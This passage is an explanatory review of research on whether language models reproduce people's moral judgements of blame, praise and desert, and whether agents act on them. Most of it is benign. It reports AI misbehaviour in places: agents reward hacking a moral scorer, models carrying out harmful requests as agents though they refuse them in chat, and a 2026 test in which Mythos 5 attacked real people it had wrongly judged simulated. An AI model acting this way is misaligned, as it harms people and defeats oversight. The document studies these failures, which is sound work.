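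The published formula for praise seems to contain a mistake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted scores not to exceed 1. But if a rescuer raises someone's chance of survival by 0.7 at an extra cost of 20, and M (the counterpart of N) is 100, the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.06. They presumably meant 0.2 instead of 1.2, which gives 0.76. They hoped to run experiments on how people assign praise.

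*Lucky or clever?* proposes a different model for both credit and blame. It predicts that people get credit for a good outcome if their action raises the observer's expectations of their future behaviour, and blame for a bad outcome if it lowers those expectations. Neither approach determines the size of a bonus.

### Consistent answers from inconsistent inputs

Anyone with a calculator can find that slip in the formula for praise, which is one advantage of this approach. The landlord could see that his score depends on N and argue that 100 is too harsh. A legislature could debate the number and publish its choice. Formulas also always give the same answer for the same inputs, unlike the judges who sentenced the same offender differently on two occasions. The order of the cases doesn't affect the result, and neither does the offender's name unless someone includes it as a variable.

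But the formula guarantees the same score only when officials enter the same numbers. With N at 100, an official who puts the risk from the faulty boiler at 0.8 gives the landlord a score of 0.56, while one who puts it at 0.5 gives him 0.32. Hindsight can still affect the score through these estimates. Kneer and Machery's respondents estimated a higher risk when they knew that the child had drowned, so an official who knows that the tenant died may enter a higher probability. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that people do not have complete sets of probabilities and values in their heads, and would disagree widely about which ones a reasonable person should have.

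Models trained on survey answers don't need anyone to choose N, but they are harder to inspect. Researchers could test whether a formula makes judgements more consistent by giving several people the same written cases and asking half of them for ordinary blame ratings and half for the probabilities and costs the formula uses. If the calculated scores varied as much as the ratings, the formula would only have replaced disagreement about blame with disagreement about the inputs.

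## How well do trained models reproduce people's judgements?

A trained model gets its numbers from examples, so nobody has to choose them as they would for a formula for blame. Developers give the model many short descriptions of behaviour, each with a judgement from people, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". The model calculates a probability for each possible judgement, and training adjusts its numbers to make the recorded judgement more probable. After enough examples, the model can also judge descriptions that were not in its training data.

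### What a single label leaves out

Suppose 100 people judge a case and 60 of them call it wrong. Developers could train a model on all 100 answers. The usual method penalises the model by −log p for each answer, where p is the probability it gave to that answer. If q is its probability for "wrong", the average penalty is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.6, so the model learns how people divided. If the developers keep only the majority answer, the penalty is −log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. Training then pushes the model to treat this case like one that all 100 people called wrong.

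An accuracy test that uses majority labels does not measure whether a model captures disagreement among people. If 40 out of 100 people disagree that an act is wrong, a model that answers "wrong" still gets full marks.

Developers first trained models to reproduce people's moral judgements on a large scale in two projects from 2021. ETHICS, a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains crowd-workers' labels for questions about everyday morality, duties, justice, welfare and character. Some of the justice questions are about what people deserve, such as whether a man who sold a customer a nice truck can reasonably say he deserves that customer's recommendation. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined ETHICS with four other datasets into 1.7 million judgements and used them to train a model called Delphi. Delphi's answers changed sensibly with context.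 For example, it called killing a bear OK to save a child, but wrong to please a child or when no reason was given.

Delphi matched people's recorded judgements on 92.8% of examples not used in its training, compared with 60.2% for the general-purpose model GPT-3. These examples came from the same datasets as Delphi's training data, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on other kinds of case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi had biases and gave inconsistent answers.

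Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral principles. Its answers gave the most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and the least to loyalty. These priorities resemble those of young Americans, and what is known about the crowd-workers suggests that they were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Some of Delphi's answers made little sense together. It agreed with statements like "I am proud of my country's history" and almost always agreed with the same statements when they began with "sometimes", although people usually take "sometimes" to mean "not always".

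Delphi could label an act good, bad or "discretionary". The third label covers both acts that nobody minds and acts that half of people condemn and half approve of. Fraser and colleagues also expected that averaging over labellers with different views could make a model's principles inconsistent, even if each labeller's principles were consistent.

### Agreement with the average

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026), Dillion, Liu and colleagues had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The correlation between a language model's ratings and people's average ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. Half the scenarios came from earlier studies, so the models may have seen them in training. For the 72 new scenarios, the correlations were slightly lower, from 0.89 to 0.95.

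A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be too extreme, just as a harsh judge's sentences can correlate perfectly with a lenient judge's. GPT-5's ratings were typically off by about one point, and those of Qwen-3-32B, a smaller model, by about 0.75. When Dillion and colleagues split the human respondents into random halves, their averages differed by only 0.23 points.

An earlier comparison led by the communication researcher Matthew Grizzard found the same problem. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings of two OpenAI models correlated highly with those of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

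These studies measured judgements of how moral an act was, not of what anyone deserved. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) came closer to judgements of desert by having three people relabel each of 500 items selected from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of all items, and on 82% to 88% of the 100 justice items.

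Two annotators also agreed with each other 88% of the time, but this doesn't show that the models are as good as people, because the majority view of three people is less erratic than one person's view and so easier to match. With three annotators and two possible labels, 88% agreement between pairs means that annotators agreed with the majority about 94% of the time on average, partly because the majority included their own vote.

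The models were less likely than people to say that someone deserved something. People gave "deserved" as the reason for 52% of their justice labels and "not deserved" for 37%, while the three models gave "deserved" for 44% and "not deserved" for 46%. All three people who judged the truck seller's claim thought he deserved his customer's recommendation, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all rejected it. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the models' judgements often depend on something more like a formal entitlement, whereas people accept that a good deed deserves one in return. The annotators came from a group of five people with similar Central European backgrounds, so other people might agree with the models.

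Models can also agree with people about how responsible someone is but disagree about what should follow. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on cases where two patients need the same kidney. One patient has no history of unhealthy behaviour and the other does, such as heavy drinking. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the second patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people.

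However, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the first patient, while most models nearly always chose at random between the two. Models using extended reasoning gave it to the first patient 9.4% of the time, and the others 24.7%. The models also rated deciding by past behaviour as much more unfair than people did (5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale). Many people would agree with the models' choice, on the grounds that a hospital should not treat illness as a punishment. But someone who checked only the responsibility ratings would have expected the models to choose as people do.

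Models and people also disagree about motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or a newspaper. The models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated with the first group's at 0.90 to 0.95.

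A correlation this high is weak evidence of agreement when there are only four averages to compare. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 but gave almost the same rating to a doctor who kept quiet (4.09) and one who went to a newspaper (4.08). The models differed more clearly from people when rating motives. People in the first group thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than one who kept quiet. All five models rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People give more praise for good motives, so a model that rates motives too highly could recommend rewards that people would think undeserved.

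Some differences between models' and people's judgements depend on the kind of wrongdoing. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models ranked the types of wrongdoing roughly as people did, but rated disloyalty and disrespect for authority less severely and unfairness more severely. A company that used such a model to judge employees' conduct might find it too forgiving of someone who betrayed a colleague.

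### What models praise

There is less evidence about good behaviour. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, studied which plans models praise when a user mentions them. In an earlier study, 234 people had scored 116 actions from 0 (least acceptable) to 1 (most acceptable). Peterson dropped eight that were vague or duplicated, turned the rest into 2,016 messages, such as "I'm overwhelmed, so I'm just going to blame the government", and sent them to six models from 2024 or earlier.

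A reply scored 1 if it praised or encouraged the plan, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was critical. Peterson then subtracted the score for the opposite action. For example, if a model praised a plan to be a good person and criticised a plan to be a bad person, being a good person scored 2. The rank correlation between these praise scores and the human scores ranged from 0.65 for Llama 3 70B to 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

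These correlations may overstate how closely the models match people. The 116 actions had been public since 2021, so the models may have learned from them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also first sorted the replies into praise and criticism, which could have favoured its own replies. The actions range from plainly good to plainly bad, so a model could do well just by telling good from bad. When Peterson compared actions within one category, some models matched people less closely.

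The human scores measured whether an action was acceptable, not whether it deserved a reward. Smiling at a friend scored 0.98, but hardly anyone would think it deserved a reward. Models might also congratulate users on a plan simply to be friendly, whereas people normally give rewards for things already done. The study therefore shows that models mostly encourage what people approve of, but not whether they can tell an ordinary kindness from one that goes far beyond duty, as they would need to do to hand out rewards.

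### The spread of answers

A model that predicted every average rating perfectly could still miss how much people disagree. For example, if ten people rate three acts from −4 to 4 and a model always gives one fixed rating per act, its output doesn't show how widely the ten people's ratings of each act vary.

| Act | People's ratings | People's average | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a charity box | All −3 | −3 | −3 |
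| Reporting a friend to the police for a minor crime | Five −4, five 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a lost wallet | All 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model's correlation with the averages is 1, but it rates the second act as neutral, which none of the ten people did. The average would also be 0 if all ten had rated the act neutral, so matching the average cannot show that a model has learned about the disagreement.

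Researchers have often tried to reproduce the spread of human judgements by asking a model the same question many times and treating the replies as if they came from different people. The replies can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, but this randomness does not represent people with different views, and it often produces too little variety. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an attempt to repeat published psychology experiments on GPT-3.5, in which six studies could not be analysed because the model gave nearly the same answer every time.

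Dillion and colleagues compared ways of using models to predict how much people's ratings vary. They asked each of four models to rate every scenario 500 times, and also to estimate either the share of people who would choose each point on the scale or the average and standard deviation of people's ratings. The repeated ratings were among the worst predictors of the variation in people's ratings, and the direct estimates were generally better.

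The best question to ask depended on the model. GPT-5 estimated the shares well, but GPT-3.5 did not, and Qwen-3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Models therefore contain some information about disagreement that is missing from their ratings, and a developer who trains an agent on those ratings would lose it.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' judgements differ from people's on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Earlier studies of this forum usually kept only the verdict of the majority or of the most popular comment. Russo and colleagues kept all 51,776 verdicts and asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

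The researchers then compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model replies that did. If 50% of people and 84% of replies found it acceptable, the gap would be 0.34. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models when people were almost evenly divided. A model that always gave the same verdict would have a gap of about 0.5 in those cases, so the GPT models did only somewhat better. Mixing replies from several models reduced the gap only to about 0.30.

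Part of the gap may arise because the models did not judge exactly what the Reddit users had read. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to stop the models from recognising them. But rewriting would not easily explain why the gap grew with disagreement. Models that mostly give the majority view would be expected to produce that pattern.

Describing a person to a model helps it predict that person's answers a little. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, country, religion and other details of real people who had answered a survey about family values. Its predictions correlated at only 0.28 with those people's answers. Part of the error may be noise, because people do not always give the same answer twice, but much of it is probably because a few such details reveal little about someone's values.

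### Changing the wording

A model should give the same judgement when only the presentation of a case changes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this on dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. An earlier study had asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", or swapped them, the models' preferences changed and often reversed.

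Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the earlier study that could make a preference for a label look like a moral preference. If a model always picks Case 1, and Case 1 spares the young more often than Case 2 does, the model will seem to favour the young. Once they balanced the cases, some models' choices on several questions looked random. The models did much better when one option was clearly right, and rewording did not greatly affect their accuracy. These are older models, including Llama 2 7B, so the size of the problem may have changed. Swapping the labels is an easy way to test for it.

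Models' ratings can also change too little when a scenario's meaning changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of 30 scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings of the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.54, while the correlations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much higher. Dillion and colleagues object that some of the new scenarios were nonsense, such as someone rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten". When they tested models on their own new scenarios, which made sense, the models' ratings were similar to people's.

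*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini and a Gemini model also rated the same acts differently depending on the user's role stated in the prompt. Ratings were often harsher when the user was a debt collector and more lenient when the user was a judge. For nearly every act, the role explained more than 14% of the variation in a model's ratings, though that can still be a small shift if the ratings hardly vary.

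In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models apply one ethical stance coherently. They wrote four scenarios, including one in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three questions emphasising duties, three emphasising consequences and three emphasising character, then gave the resulting 36 prompts to three small open models.

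The researchers used Gemini and human annotators to translate each reply into statements of formal logic, such as "it is obligatory to consider alternatives". They looked for contradictions between replies about the same scenario and stance. The three replies for each scenario make three pairs, so each model had 12 pairs per stance across the four scenarios. The table shows how many pairs conflicted, calculated from the results for each scenario.

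| Stance | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Consequences | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Character | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

Overall, 19 of the 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. The figure of "up to 78%" in the paper's abstract comes from only nine pairs, all about duties in the dementia scenario, of which seven conflicted.

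Even 18% may be too high. One dementia question describes lying as a violation of duty and asks whether it is right, while another describes telling the truth as needlessly rigid and asks whether that is right. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues discuss, Llama weighed honesty against compassion in both replies and reached no firm verdict. They counted the pair as a conflict because the logical statements "do not completely align", which is a much weaker fault than approving of an act in one reply and forbidding it in another. They also did not test people on the same questions, so the results cannot show whether models are less coherent than people.

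### Which errors do models share with people?

People are inconsistent too. They switched sides on 14% of dilemmas after a week, and they gave different answers when asked who deserved "less" punishment instead of "more". Some of the models' errors resemble human ones, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. For example, people are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several if they have to push the victim themselves. *A moral Turing test* found the same effect in two versions of GPT-3.5.

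Anger makes people punish more harshly, even when its cause has nothing to do with the case. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model Qwen3 also assigned harsher punishments when researchers steered it towards anger. An angry tone in a prompt might have a similar effect, but the experiment doesn't show that the model feels anger or would become harsher without the steering.

Other errors seem specific to models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that several open models gave worse moral ratings to sentences with worse grammar, but people did not. Many models also confused moral and economic value. In a set of sentences where people's moral ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with economic value, the correlation between moral and economic ratings was 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B. If a model like this judged written accounts of employees' work, it might rate someone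 as less deserving because the account was badly written or the work brought in little money.

Errors specific to models can do more damage than individual people's errors, even if they are no larger. One respondent's momentary mistake has little effect on the average of a thousand people's answers. But if a thousand employers use the same model, its bias towards good grammar skews how all their employees are judged in the same direction, and asking the model again does not remove the bias.

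Developers can remove some of these errors by presenting the same case in different ways. Suppose a model picks the first person named 70% of the time, regardless of what they did. If the developers ask about Maria and Tom in both orders, the model will pick each of them half the time on average, which shows that it has no preference between them. Developers could also correct the grammar of every account before giving it to the model.

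Errors that models share with people are harder to find, because a test against human ratings counts them as correct. Most people who compare Anna, whose son drowned, with Beth blame the two mothers equally, but when each person reads about only one mother, those who read about Anna assign more blame. A model that blamed Anna more would score well against these separate ratings.

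## Does an agent that judges correctly also act correctly?

A model that predicts people's moral judgements affects an agent's actions only if a developer connects the two. The developer can use the model as a filter that blocks any action it scores as too immoral. Another option is to make the score part of the reward signal, the number that training increases, so that the agent loses points for immoral actions and learns to take fewer of them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, recommend combining explicit moral principles with learning, because nobody can write a rule for every situation an agent might meet.

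Suppose an agent in a game expects 6 points if it steals a key and 4 if it searches for another one. A penalty of 0.5 points for stealing reduces the 6 to 5.5, so the agent still steals. It will do so whenever the extra points from stealing exceed the penalty. A filter blocks the theft however many points it would bring, but it has to evaluate an action before anyone knows the result.

### Text games with a conscience

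*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tried both methods on 25 text adventure games, in which players type commands and earn points for solving puzzles. The games often reward the wrong things. One gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, while another gives none for helping an old man. When experts played the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral.

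To measure this, students spent six months reading the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant action. They graded bad actions from 1 to 3, giving attempted theft 1, theft 2 and murder 3. The agent's "conscience" was a separate language model trained on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. It scored each action the agent was considering. If the score was above a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the action's expected value, which in effect banned it. In other runs, the agent instead lost 0.5 points of reward for each immoral action. The researchers also tested a "perfect" conscience that used the students' labels.

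| Conscience | How it affected the agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Trained | Penalty in the reward signal | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Trained | Filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect | Penalty in the reward signal | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect | Filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The trained conscience reduced harm by 39% when it worked as a filter. The paper's text also gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, though two of them account for about half the total reduction.

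With a perfect conscience, the filter removed almost all the harm, and the rest came from situations where the agent had no harmless option. Most of the harm that got past the trained conscience was therefore due to its mistakes, which is unsurprising, since it was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions. For an agent with a filter, judging correctly was nearly enough to act correctly. But when the perfect conscience only changed the reward signal, the agent still did 40% as much harm as it did with no conscience.

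These agents won less than 4% of the available points, and behaving better barely lowered their scores. Experts who finished the games did much more harm, averaging 14.12 on the same measure, even though they took few unnecessary immoral actions. A strict filter might therefore stop a more capable agent from finishing some games.

### Learning from ratings of 50 actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used people's ratings directly as the reward signal. They rewrote 50 items from the justice part of ETHICS as actions, and people rated how moral each action was. For example, a claim that people deserve to pick up illegal items at the post office became the action of picking them up. The rewriting removed the question of what people deserve, so the ratings don't measure what anyone deserves for these actions.

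The agent had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions. On each turn it chose from ten of them, and its reward was the chosen action's average rating plus a little random variation. It also had a table of how similar the actions were, which a language model had produced. If stealing candy brought a low reward, the agent would expect a low reward from similar actions too. After the 1,000 turns, it had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

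Agents chose more moral actions when their similarity tables were closer to people's views of which actions are alike, both while learning and when faced with new actions. They also took fewer actions that people had rated below 50 out of 100. So people's ratings can guide an agent's choices, even for some actions it has never tried.

The task was easier than most real ones because the new actions came from the same set as the old ones and no choice affected what happened later. The feedback was also far steadier than one person's would be. Its random variation was typically only about one point on a 100-point scale, while people's ratings of the same dilemma often shift by much more within a week.

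### How a good score can lead to bad conduct

An agent that tries to maximise a moral score may find and exploit the score's errors. Tennant and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent trained on an approximate measure produces results that nobody intended. Suppose there are 100 ways to cheat at a task, and a moral model has a 95% chance of recognising each one. The model would score about 95% on a questionnaire about these 100 cases. But if its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An agent that tries all 100 and repeats whichever ones are rewarded would then almost certainly learn to cheat.

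Some of these errors are easy to exploit. Several models give worse moral ratings to badly written sentences, so an agent rewarded according to such a model's ratings of its reports could increase its reward by improving its grammar.

The agent may also face cases unlike any that people judged. The conscience in the text games learned from everyday situations, but it had to judge moves such as blowing pepper in a butler's face.

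Surveys usually ask about single acts, whereas an agent takes many in a row. Reading a colleague's draft, copying a paragraph and submitting a report could each get a good rating, although together they are plagiarism. Breaking a neighbour's window sounds bad unless the next step is to rescue a child from a fire. People could rate whole sequences instead, but there are too many to rate them all. An agent with ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences.

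### Trolleys in a grid world

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of choices in 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley dilemma. The agent can pull levers or push bystanders on its way to a goal. It usually gets 100 points for reaching the goal, loses one point per step, and loses 100 if it is harmed. Harm to anyone else affects only a separate morality score.

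To calculate the morality score, designers rank a set of norms and give each one enough weight to outweigh all those below it. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can flip a switch, so that the trolley kills three other people instead, or push a bystander in front of it, so that only the bystander dies. One norm forbids killing someone by pushing them, and the other favours fewer deaths. The higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The formula gives these scores, where 1 is the best possible.

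| Agent's choice | Deaths | Score if not pushing ranks higher | Score if fewer deaths ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The score for the same conduct depends heavily on how the designers rank the norms. With the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores nearly the same as one that flips the switch. This may be why an agent that moved at random scored 0.955 in one scenario, since it would rarely push anyone to their death.

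Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. Agents trained only to earn task points did worse than random movement in 12 of them. Agents that also lost points for breaking the norms did best in all 14, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996.

Another training method used the same information about broken norms to try to keep violations below a limit. Its agents did worse than agents moving at random in 13 of the 14 combinations. The information came directly from the simulation, so mistaken moral judgements cannot explain the failure. Whether agents given correct judgements acted well depended on how they learned from them.

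### What models say they would do

A developer can ask a language model how it would act. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which six models read short stories about someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each model answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it and whether the model itself would report it.

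On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what is right or what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. They predicted that people would report friends and relatives less often than strangers. Training an agent on these predictions would produce a very different agent from training it on the models' answers about what is right.

The models' answers about what they would do matched their stated moral judgements, but none of them had the chance to report anyone. Those answers may just have been further judgements about what is right.

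Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence of what an agent will do. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that highlights the moral issue, and usually a few possible answers. An agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and chat messages, and then make its own plan. It also reacts to the results of earlier steps, and the software around it may give it a memory or prompt it to plan ahead.

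If a questionnaire describes an employee who stayed late to finish a sick colleague's work, a model may judge whether she deserves a bonus as most people would. An agent in charge of bonuses would first have to work out from timestamps and messages that she had done it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat, but often carried them out when working as agents. In another study they cite, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is less relevant, because it shows only that agents can do more than chatbots. They call the evidence preliminary and accept that the question is open. Their objection doesn't apply to tests of how well a model predicts people's judgements, unless someone treats a good result as evidence of how an agent will behave.

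### An agent that acted against its own answer

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. AISI (2026) then investigated why the model had attempted the attack.

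*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations recreating the situation, the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether attacking would be harmful. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

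The model could recognise the harm, so it might have appeared safe on a questionnaire about the same situation. But during the task, it often concluded without good grounds that the people were part of a simulation. Asking about harm may have drawn its attention to harm it otherwise explained away.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it uses with its generally released models, so these figures don't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

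### Testing conduct instead of answers

Researchers can also test what an agent does when acting well requires a sacrifice. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, give the example of a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer stops coming once the date moves elsewhere, helping others was probably not the main motive.

Mao and colleagues built a similar test for AI agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent can reach and eat any of the fruit. A short agent can eat only yellow fruit and often fails to pick it, so it benefits when the tall agent picks yellow fruit and drops it. The researchers put a desert between the yellow and red fruit, then made it wider. The tall agent can't eat while crossing, so it gives up more eating time to help when the desert is wider.

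They trained three tall agents with a reward signal that included a penalty for getting ahead of the short agent:

reward = own reward − β × (own recent rewards − partner's recent rewards)

The penalty applies only when the tall agent's recent rewards are higher than its partner's. If its rewards are 10 and its partner's are 4, it loses 4.5 points when β is 0.75 and 1.5 points when β is 0.25. The agent with a β of 0.75 helped most as the desert grew, while the agent with a β of 0.25 stopped helping once doing so reduced its own reward.

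This doesn't yet show that the first agent helped for a moral reason. It might be slow to give up any behaviour that becomes disadvantageous. Mao and colleagues therefore propose that an agent should also cut back on morally neutral behaviour when that becomes disadvantageous. They had not run this comparison, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' morality.

A similar test would suit an agent that awards bonuses under a budget. Testers could gradually increase the share of the budget that a deserved bonus uses up, and record when the agent stops paying bonuses to people it says deserve them. For comparison, they could also raise the cost of something morally neutral, such as the format of its reports. If the agent gave up the format early but kept paying the bonuses, it would meet both of Mao and colleagues' conditions.

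An agent might still behave differently if it believed the employees were imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had concluded that a situation involving real people was simulated.

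## When people disagree, whose judgement should a machine follow?

People agree closely on how crimes rank by seriousness, and one might argue that a machine should adopt this ranking because so many people share it. The philosopher Michael Moore argues similarly for retributivism, the view that we should punish wrongdoers because they deserve to suffer. He starts from cases such as a man who killed his girlfriend because she slipped out of his embrace in her sleep. Moore expects that anyone who imagined having done this would feel so guilty that no suffering would seem undeserved, and he infers a general principle from such judgements. He thinks moral facts exist and ordinary people can perceive them. On this view, agreement is evidence of those facts, much as it is when many witnesses describe the same event.

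In *Does suffering suffice?*, Bauer and Poama (2020) surveyed about 900 people online to test Moore's claims that people widely hold this view and that deserved suffering is enough to make a punishment just. They counted the first claim as supported if desert was the most popular aim of punishment, which is a lenient standard.

It did not meet that standard when respondents named the most important aim of punishment in their own words. Only 12% mentioned suffering, compared with 35% for deterrence and 32% for rehabilitation. When respondents ranked five aims, giving offenders what they deserve came first for 23.7% and last for 23.8%. Yet when asked whether criminals deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good, 70% chose a number above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. These answers are compatible, because someone can think that a criminal deserves to suffer and still care more about preventing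 the next crime. People may also misreport their reasons. Bauer and Poama cite studies in which people said they favoured deterrence but set sentences by the seriousness of the crime.

To test the second claim, they described a rapist called David who received ten years in prison. A head injury had made him very unlikely to reoffend, and his sentence would not deter anyone else. Versions of the story differed in how David felt in prison and whether he apologised and offered to help victims of sexual abuse. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far justice had been done.

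| David in prison | Made no amends | Tried to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Very unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Respondents gave higher justice ratings when David was happy and sorry than when he was miserable and unrepentant. Suffering also raised the ratings, but by less than making amends did, so Bauer and Poama call the evidence for the second claim mixed. They doubt that suffering is enough for justice, because amends made the punishment seem more just. A retributivist could reply that remorse improves a punishment that was already just. Bauer and Poama answer that accepting substantially less justice than we could have is itself unjust, but by that standard hardly any punishment would be just. David also served ten years in every version, and the survey did not ask whether the state should have punished him at all, which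 is what Moore's principle addresses. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that most people put desert first than against the claim that desert is enough to justify punishment.

Agreement on a ranking can hide disagreement about its basis. Someone who cares about deterrence and someone who cares about desert may both rank rape above theft but disagree about whether to imprison David.

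### Evidence and legitimacy

Wide agreement might be evidence that a judgement is correct. It might also make it legitimate for a machine to act on the judgement, even if the judgement is wrong.

Whether agreement is good evidence depends on why people agree. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because of a common prejudice, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Asking more people makes the majority more reliable in the first situation and less reliable in the second, but the survey results look the same in both.

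Even if people agreed perfectly about what someone deserves, their agreement would show only what they believe, and we would need a further premise to conclude that they are right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the mistake of skipping that premise, known as the "naturalistic fallacy". They contrast "mimetic" alignment, in which a system imitates human values, with "anchored" alignment, which ties it to ethical principles.

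The premise can come from reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Bauer and Poama argue that anyone who uses this method must take lay people's considered judgements as seriously as philosophers', because there is evidence that philosophers' intuitions are no better. Popular judgements are then a starting point that further argument can overturn.

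Legitimacy depends on more than good judgement. A town council may set a fine too high, but residents have a reason to accept it if they can vote the council out. They have much less reason to accept a better-judged fine from a company's software. An online survey, however large, doesn't authorise anybody to punish. Whose answers count also depends on what they are used for. A researcher looking for evidence can reasonably discount respondents who contradict themselves from one week to the next, but those people still get the same vote as everyone else in an election.

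### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Combining judgements can go wrong even when every respondent reasons correctly. Suppose three people agree that an actor deserves punishment if and only if he both caused the harm and intended it, but they disagree about the facts.

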